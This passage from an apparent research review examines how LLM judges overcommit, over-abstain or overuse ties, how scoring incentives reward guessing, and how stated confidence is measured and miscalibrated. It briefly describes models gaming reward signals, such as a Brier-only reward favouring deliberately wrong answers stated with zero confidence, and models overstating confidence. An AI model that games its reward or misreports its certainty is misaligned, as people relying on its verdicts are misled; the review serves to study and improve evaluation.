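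On the AVeriTeC claims, such rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%. Pavlíček and colleagues again saw both the judges' own abstentions and verdicts changed by rules when they gave fixed sets of evidence to ten judges from eight model families. They didn't check whether the evidence in that test was complete. Saving the judge's original verdict next to the final one would let a developer see which abstentions were the judge's own. For contradictions like the Labor Day one, asking the judge again or passing the item to a person would make more sense than recording "not enough information".

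### Ties where one answer is better

Judges that compare two answers can overuse "tie" in the same way. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that a common way of reducing bias can cause this. Judges often prefer an answer that displays citations, even if they add nothing. When two answers differed only in that one displayed sources, GPT-5.5 chose that one 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. A strict instruction to ignore such features made all three return a tie every time, which was the right verdict for those pairs.

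The researchers then tested 100 pairs with a real difference in quality. In each pair, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the plain answer gave all the supporting steps, while the answer with citations left out or weakened one of those steps. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the plain answer as the instructions became stricter. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

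| Judge | No warning | Mild warning | Correctness first | Tie required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 43% | 52% |

The last column is an extreme case because its prompt required the judge to return a tie whenever two answers had the same correct conclusion and differed only in features such as citations, style or supporting detail.

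The "correctness first" column is more worrying, because its prompt resembles ordinary advice for reducing bias. It told the judge to consider correctness first and not to reward citations, length or polish, but explicitly allowed more complete support to break a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still returned a tie in 28.5% of its verdicts, and Gemma-3-12B in 57%. Claude called 42 of the 100 pairs a tie when counted by pair rather than by separate verdict, and people agreed on only about five of them.

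The judges showed no bias on these pairs, almost always choosing the better answer without any warning. The bias appeared on another 100 pairs, where the difference was so small that people usually called a tie. There, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer with citations 50.5% of the time. The mild warning, which only told the judge not to prefer a response just because it looked well sourced, reduced this rate to zero for all three commercial judges. Stricter wording couldn't reduce it further and made some judges miss real differences. This favours starting with a mild warning and checking the judge on pairs with known differences before making the warning stricter.

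What a tie means therefore depends on the pair. Zhao and colleagues treat it as correct when the two answers have equivalent content, and as a sign of reasonable uncertainty when people can't reliably choose between them. When people clearly prefer one answer, a tie means the judge has missed a difference. The overall tie rate combines all three kinds of tie, so it can't show whether a judge uses ties well.

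The researchers also tried a procedure with two calls to the judge. The first call reduces each answer to a fixed set of fields, such as its conclusion, supporting facts and missing steps, and removes the citations. The second compares the two records. With this procedure, judges chose the better answer 96.5% to 100% of the time on the same 100 pairs. Part of this success may come from the first call, which already records which steps are missing. The procedure cost more than five times as much as a single call.

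*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports high tie rates, but its judges had no tie option. Four small open-weight models had to choose the more relevant of two passages for a search query. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. Between 24% and 45% of the pairs were ties, even though people had rated one passage higher in every pair. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

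Yu and colleagues interpret these reversals as failures to see a difference in relevance. But position bias can also reverse the choice of a model that slightly prefers the better passage, so the study doesn't show how often the models would have called a tie if allowed to.

When the same models rated one passage at a time, they were too generous. With a choice of "relevant" or "not relevant", they rated 19% to 45% of passages higher than people did, and 2% to 11% lower. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top score but often gave it a middle one, which can look cautious but still overrates the passage.

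### Does the way models are scored teach them to guess?

One possible explanation for overcommitment is how developers test language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure should still guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. Under the same scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers who use such scores to choose and train models therefore favour guessing.

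The same researchers developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Most of the popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined. In another test, four leading models answered each question twice and declined if the answers were inconsistent. This reduced both wrong answers and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

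They propose stating the scoring in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining to answer earns t, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty for mistakes in the previous section gives the same threshold when t equals L/(1 + L). If t is zero, the model should guess. When prompts stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so its earlier disadvantage came partly from prompts that didn't say wrong guesses would lose no points.

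Xu mentions this explanation for overcommitment but doesn't test it, and Kalai and colleagues tested models that answered questions, not judges. The explanation fits the finding that judges underuse both "conflicting" and "not enough information". However, a judge's incentive differs somewhat, because an accuracy score gives full credit for answering "conflicting" when the claim is labelled conflicting, whereas "I don't know" never earns a point on an ordinary factual question.

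Even on a benchmark that rewards undecided labels properly, scoring by accuracy could still discourage judges from using them because they are rare. In AVeriTeC's development set, 305 of the 500 claims are refuted, and only 73 have one of the two undecided labels. A judge that can't tell whether a claim is refuted or conflicting will usually score better by answering "refutes".

Neither version of the explanation accounts for judges that decline too often, such as the larger ones in Pavlíček and colleagues' test. Xu's results show that a few sentences in the prompt can greatly change how often a judge gives a directional verdict, so any habit from training is not fixed. A direct test would give the same judge the same claims three times, with the prompt setting the penalty for a wrong directional verdict at zero, one or four points. If the judge understood the penalties and could assess its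 own uncertainty, it should give fewer directional verdicts as the penalty rose, and the ones it replaced with "undecided" should mostly have been wrong.

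## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A confidence threshold did little for Xu's panel because the panel was almost as confident when it overcommitted as when it correctly took a side. Stated confidence can also be too high across all verdicts. Researchers measure these failures with different statistics, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that all of the standard measures need only the confidence of each verdict and whether the verdict was right.

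### Three measures on 100 verdicts

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence, and someone checks them against known labels.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It sorts the N verdicts into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and weights each bin B_m by its size:

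$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For this judge, the ECE is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.135. ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show the direction of the error, and an underconfident judge could also have an ECE of 0.135.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

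$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A correct verdict stated with 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The sum here is 20.325, so the Brier score is 0.203. If a judge states confidence c and its true chance of being right is p, its expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is lowest when c equals p, so a judge does best by stating its true chance of being right.

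The AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Pairing each of the 75 right verdicts with each of the 25 wrong ones gives 1,875 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 708 pairs, the two tie in 789, and the wrong verdict has the higher confidence in 378. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (708 + 394.5)/1,875 = 0.588, not much better than the 0.5 expected from random confidence scores.

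### Better numbers, same ranking

Someone with labelled verdicts can recalibrate this judge by replacing each stated confidence with the judge's accuracy at that level, so 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.85 becomes 0.70, and 0.60 stays the same. The next table compares the recalibrated confidences with the original ones and with stating 0.75, the judge's overall accuracy, for every verdict.

| Confidence used | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
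|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.135 | 0.203 | 0.588 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.183 | 0.588 |
| 0.75 every time | 0 | 0.188 | 0.500 |

Recalibration removes all of the calibration error but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the verdicts stay in the same order. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that this holds for any strictly increasing adjustment. The recalibrated confidences still barely separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Their Brier score is only slightly better than that of always stating 0.75, while the original confidences scored worse than that constant.

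An ECE of zero on the verdicts used for the adjustment is also no guarantee for new verdicts. With few labels, it is safer to fit one or two parameters than a separate correction for every level. Temperature scaling fits one, T:

$$c_{\text{new}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With T = 2, the three confidences become 0.81, 0.70 and 0.55, and the ECE falls to 0.014. Platt scaling is similar but fits a slope and a shift.

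Afrin and Shihab tested how well such corrections transfer between tasks. Eight small open-weight judges rated answers from eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and code. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. This is slightly different from confidence in a verdict, because a judge that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.05 has judged it well. The AUROC here measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

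Before correction, the average ECE was 0.393 and the average AUROC was 0.611. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.281 when fitted on a different task, and to 0.254 when fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the task itself. The AUROC stayed at 0.611 in both cases.

Corrections fitted on another task can also make a judge's probabilities worse. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on the 16 labels from the target task. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose uncorrected probabilities were better, the transferred Platt scaling worsened the score in 55% of transfers. A developer with a small labelling budget should therefore spend it on the task the judge will do.

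### What a perfectly calibrated judge would score

Even a perfectly calibrated judge will usually have an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero on a finite sample, so zero is the wrong baseline. If a judge's 95% verdicts are right 95% of the time in the long run, it still won't get exactly 57 of every 60 right. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

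Even if the judge in the example were perfectly calibrated, and so right 95%, 85% and 60% of the time at its three confidence levels, its ECE would average 0.041 on 100 verdicts and 0.013 on 1,000. The measured ECE of 0.135 is far above 0.041, so this judge is clearly miscalibrated, but an ECE of 0.05 on the same sample would be only weak evidence of miscalibration.

A simulation can estimate this baseline for a real judge. It marks each verdict as right with a probability equal to the judge's stated confidence, calculates the ECE, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a similar simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using confidence scores modelled on those of an image classifier. With 200 predictions and 15 bins, the standard ECE was large even though the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

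Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the number of bins, because more bins leave fewer items in each, which adds noise and pushes the ECE up. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the size of this bias depends on a model's accuracy, so changing the number of bins can change which of two models looks better calibrated. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of items over bins of equal width. They also found that the standard ECE picked the best recalibration method for only three of ten image classifiers, while their less biased version picked it for seven.

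Afrin and Shihab calculated each expected calibration error (ECE) from 24 answers in four bins. With samples that small, even a perfectly calibrated judge stating confidences near 0.8 would show an ECE of about 0.13. Some of the 0.254 that remained after their best correction is therefore probably noise. This is one reason they rely mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure, neither of which needs bins.

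### Too sure on hard questions, too modest on easy ones

Early research on stated confidence tested models that answer questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that a language model could learn, with extra training, to state probabilities that tracked its accuracy well, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) recount in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. In two later papers, researchers simply asked models for their confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, for models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, but that calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

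That trend only partly holds in more recent results. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were deliberately impossible to answer without having been at the scene, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than this baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newest.

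Larger models generally get better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so these results don't show how much of the difference is due to calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

Question difficulty explains much of this variation. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems from a law school admission test, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

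To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked the models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the probability that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the real figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they gave 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the real probability did. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

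People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It matters for judges because a good overall expected calibration error (ECE) can hide it. Suppose a judge states 85% confidence on every item and is right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. If there are five easy items for every two hard ones, its overall accuracy is 85% and its ECE is zero. Yet it is overconfident by 25 points on the hard items, where people most need a warning. Evaluators should therefore measure calibration separately on easy and hard items when they have enough labels.

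One of the six sets is closer to judging, because the models stated how likely someone else's answer was to be correct. About half of these answers were deliberately false. The stated probabilities were again too high on average, which here means that the models were too lenient. A judge that is overconfident in the usual sense could just as easily be too harsh.

### How overconfident judges are

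The most direct evidence on judges comes from *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, in which Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench. This benchmark has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge picked an answer and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 11.8% to 74.2%.

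The researchers also tried an ensemble, which they call LLM-as-a-Fuser. One model, the fuser, reads the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several judges, then gives its own verdict and confidence. The table compares six models working alone and as the fuser.

| Model | Accuracy alone | ECE alone | Accuracy as fuser | ECE as fuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 86.3% | 6.4% |
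| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 68.6% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 81.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 49.7% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% | 67.4% | 20.5% |

The paper doesn't explain why six of the 14 judges scored below 50%, when guessing between two answers should be right half the time. Mistral-Nemo judged only about one pair in five correctly. The scoring may have counted verdicts as wrong if they were unreadable or changed when the answers swapped places. If so, the calibration error reflects the scoring rule as well as overconfidence. The ranking of the best judges is probably more reliable than the extreme figures at the bottom.

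Ten of the 12 fusers tested had a lower ECE than the same model working alone. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy rose by 47 points and its ECE fell by 54, so most of the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than lower stated confidence. A simple majority vote without any fuser also reached 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 10.8%. Qwen3-235B improved on the vote by overruling it correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times, whereas GPT-4o was right six times and wrong 112 times when it overruled the vote. Calibration got worse with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as fusers, so the method depends heavily on which model is the fuser.

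Tian and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, the TH-Score, which looks only at verdicts with very high or very low confidence (above 90% or below 10% in their main tests):

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,\text{accuracy} - 0.5} - 1\right) \times \text{percentage of verdicts in those ranges}$$

TH-Score is higher when a judge is right on many confident verdicts, which is useful to someone who plans to accept such verdicts automatically. However, it doesn't measure calibration. The judge in the 100-verdict example gives 60 verdicts with confidence above 90% and is right on 80% of them, so its TH-Score is about 21. After recalibration, no verdict has confidence above 90%, and the score drops to zero even though the judge's confidence now exactly matches its accuracy. The published scores also need care, because most are about half of what the formula gives and the paper's tables are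 inconsistent for several models.

Newer judges look considerably better calibrated, although on a different task. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested ten leading commercial models as judges on 2,700 items from AggreFact, which tests whether a text is faithful to its source. With an ordinary prompt that explained the confidence scale, calibration error ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of roughly 1% to 2% on this many items in ten equal bins, so the overconfidence is real but moderate.

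Within this group, newer models were not better calibrated. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 8.0% and GPT-5.4 had 12.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 8.4% and Sonnet 4.6 had 10.2%. Hsiao told the judges that they had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations, and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. This lowered the range of errors to 3.3–13.5%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the warning, since arguing both sides barely changed calibration error on its own. With the full prompt, older models lost 1.8 points of accuracy on average, while newer ones gained 0.7.

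A one-sentence warning could halve the error of some judges, though a judge that assessed its own chance of being right shouldn't need one. The same warning could make an underconfident judge worse. Developers will seldom be able to tell from a model's documentation whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

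### What training rewards

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may be one source of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared six open-weight models before and after this training. The models stated a percentage for each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The ECE rose in every model, from an average of 0.39 before tuning to 0.61 for the tuned models in their normal chat format. Both averages are high partly because three of every four options were wrong.

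Rewarding a model only with the negative Brier score, the obvious way to train it to state honest confidence, can favor wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine this flaw in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A model that has an 80% chance of being right and says so receives an average reward of −0.16. It would receive a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but makes the answer useless.

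Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. A model that states confidence c then earns 1 − (1 − c)² when right and −c² when wrong. If it honestly states its chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the reward encourages both honesty and effort. Tan and colleagues also design rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. They studied models solving problems, but a reward that punishes overconfidence more could suit a judge whose confident verdicts nobody checks.

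### More confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The same six models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be theirs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and one of its possible answers, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The study tested factual question answering, not judging.

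Models stated confidence percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own, and their expected calibration error was 0.18 higher. The effect ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model. When the models chose from phrases such as "high" and "very low", the average difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with a difference of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases. Three further tests, including one with mathematics problems, gave similar results.

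Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, should have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. In the multiple-choice test, though, the model had not chosen the answer. The researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, and this was enough to raise its confidence.

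Moving the answer to the user's message reduced overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the total was 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

A judge normally receives the text it evaluates in the user's message, so this effect shouldn't inflate its opinion of that text. It may inflate the judge's confidence in its verdict, though, because a schema that asks for a verdict and then a confidence makes the judge rate something it has just written in its own turn, which is where these models were most overconfident. A developer could instead send the item and the verdict back in a separate call, presented as someone else's work, and ask for the probability that the verdict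 is right. This would probably lower the stated confidence and, for an overconfident judge, improve calibration. But if confidence fell by the same amount on right and wrong verdicts, the AUROC wouldn't change, and subtracting a constant from the original confidences would work just as well.

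## What else moves the confidence number

A model states more confidence in an answer presented as its own, although the answer is no more likely to be right, so stated confidence must partly measure something besides accuracy. Requiring a number can also produce a percentage that the model would otherwise decline to give. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), six LLMs explained the output of risk models they had written for child-welfare cases, then reported their confidence. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the LLM answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but picked a category when offered confidence categories. A schema that required a number would have turned those 331 answers into percentages, and readers could not have distinguished them from the rest.

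The numbers on the scale, the model's tendency to stand by its answer, and the wording of the prompt also affect stated confidence. Nearly all the evidence comes from models answering questions, not from judges.

### A few favourite numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

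| Model | Commonest confidence | Share of answers with it | Right on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |

Answers that Gemini gave with a confidence of 100 were therefore as accurate as those Maverick gave with a confidence of 90. A program that accepted only answers with at least 95% confidence would accept all of those Gemini answers and none of the Maverick ones. Gemini was also right on 78% of all the questions, so a reader could learn almost nothing from its 100 beyond its overall accuracy.

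Dai and Wang then tried shorter scales. They compared them by metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. They convert every confidence to a 0 to 1 scale and set a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. H is the share of right answers with confidence above the cut-off, and F is the share of wrong answers above it. The measure, called meta-d′, is:

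$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, as in signal detection theory. If 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones have confidence above the cut-off, meta-d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is 0, because high confidence then doesn't indicate a right answer. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which is meant to adjust for the difficulty of the task. In principle, an M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence uses all the information the model had when it answered.

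| Scale | Average M-ratio (seven models) | Average calibration error (six models) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The 0 to 20 scale gave a higher M-ratio than the 0 to 100 scale for every model, though for GPT-5.2 the increase was only from 0.92 to 0.95. The advantage stayed the same size when Dai and Wang raised the sampling temperature for two of the models, and when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.2.

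There are reasons to be careful with this result. On the 0 to 5 scale, only a 5 exceeds either cut-off, so some of the difference between scales may come from where the few numbers a model uses most often fall. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. If Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and on 78% overall, its AUROC could be at most about 0.6, even if all the other answers were ranked perfectly, but the paper reports 0.79. The heavy use of a few round numbers is easier to believe, since several other studies found it too. A 0 to 20 scale is easy to try, but a developer should compare it with 0 to 100 on labelled verdicts from their own judge.

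Changing the ends of the scale made matters worse. When the prompt set the range at 60 to 100 and defined 60 as no confidence, the models' answers mostly stayed near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. With an unusual range of 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of the confidences were clearly outside the range, and well over half were still multiples of five. So developers can't rely on a model to use the full range the schema describes, or even to stay inside it.

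### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence of 95% may reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this idea with a design from research on decision-making in animals. A model answered a multiple-choice question. In a separate call, it was given the question and its answer, and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, using either one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100. The prompts at this stage did not mention abstaining.

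Then, in another call, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. Kumaran checked how well the earlier confidence predicted whether the answer was right and, on the same questions, whether the model later abstained. The "decision–truth gap" is the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness.

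Four models answered without reasoning, each on two benchmarks. Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option, adjusted with temperature scaling.

| Signal from the first stage | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence phrase | 0.53–0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

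Stated confidence was a weak predictor of which answers were right and usually a better predictor of which ones the model would withhold. Token probability predicted both about equally well. The median for the 0 to 100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on one benchmark, where more than 98% of its confidences were 100. A neutral prompt without the warning cut GPT-4o's abstentions on one benchmark from 72% to 35%, but stated confidence still predicted abstention better than correctness.

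### Could a simple threshold explain the gap?

A simpler explanation is that a model may estimate its chance of being right, do it badly, and abstain whenever the estimate falls below some threshold. Its confidence would then predict abstention much better than correctness, even if it reflected only that estimate.

This effect can be large. The judge with 100 verdicts from the previous section had an AUROC of 0.588 for correctness. If it withholds every verdict with a confidence below 0.90, every verdict it issues has a higher confidence than every verdict it withholds. Its AUROC for abstention is then 1, and the gap between the two AUROCs is 0.41, which is larger than any gap in Kumaran's table.

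Kumaran accepts that the gap alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, and uses residuals to do so. For each model and benchmark, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, which stands in for the model's evidence about the answer. The residual is the stated confidence minus the line's prediction. If the line predicts 85% and the model states 95%, the residual is 10 points. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of accuracy, the residual would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention.

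For the confidence phrases, the part of stated confidence that token probability didn't predict was informative about abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not about correctness (0.49). The part of token probability that stated confidence didn't predict was informative about both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence concerns commitment, not truth.

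The test rules out some versions of the simpler explanation but not all of them. Noise would fail to predict abstention only if it affected the number and left the decision alone. If the model bases both on the same faulty estimate, the error pushes both in the same direction. Let T be the real evidence and E an error that has nothing to do with correctness, both normally distributed with the same spread and an average of zero. The model's confidence is T + E, and it abstains when the sum is below zero. Given an error of size e, it commits with probability Φ(e). Writing u for Φ(e), the AUROC with which the error alone predicts abstention is:

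$$\int_0^1 2u\,(2u - u^2)\,du = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

The same error has an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness. Kumaran attributes this pattern to commitment, but here a poor estimate of accuracy produces it. The residuals show only that the report and the decision share something that token probability doesn't capture and that doesn't help to identify right answers. It could be a readiness to commit or a shared mistake in self-assessment. Either way, someone using the confidence number to find wrong verdicts faces the same problem.

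### Inside the model

Kumaran also looked at Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before it saw the prompt about abstaining. A probe trained on these activations predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. With activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness. So most of the information about the decision to abstain appeared once the model had an answer. The abstention and correctness probes also relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations, which is some evidence against a single estimate of accuracy behind both.

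The steering experiment tested for cause and effect. Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations over the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and over the 100 with the lowest, and took the difference as a "confidence direction". Kumaran computed a direction for token probability in the same way and removed its overlap with the confidence direction. Kumaran then added the rest of the confidence direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, when the model was deciding whether to abstain on 200 other questions.

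Pushing the model toward low confidence made it abstain more often, and pushing it toward high confidence made it abstain slightly less, perhaps because it seldom abstained anyway. Activity linked specifically to stated confidence can therefore influence whether the model abstains. Steering along the remaining token-probability direction also changed how often it abstained. These results don't mean that writing a particular number causes a model to abstain, and Kumaran doesn't claim so. The experiment also covers only one model, because the two directions in Gemma 3 overlapped too much to separate.

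Four reasoning models showed a similar gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. But for these models, token probability was no longer clearly the better guide to correctness, and stated confidence beat it in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. Token probability's advantage may also be hard to reproduce with judges. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that judges' token probabilities exceed 0.999 when the output is structured JSON, so they vary little.

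If judges behave like Kumaran's models, a confidence field mostly reflects how ready the judge is to issue its verdict. That would fit Xu's panel, which was almost as confident when it wrongly took a side as when it rightly did. The idea hasn't been tested on judges, but a developer could test it by asking the judge, in a second call, whether to issue each verdict or pass it to a person, and checking whether the original confidence predicts that choice better than it predicts accuracy.

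### Praise, criticism and a toaster

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how stated confidence changed when a short remark came before the question. Some remarks praised the model's last answer as perfect, some called it full of mistakes, and others were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The test covered eight classification tasks and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

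| Text added to the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

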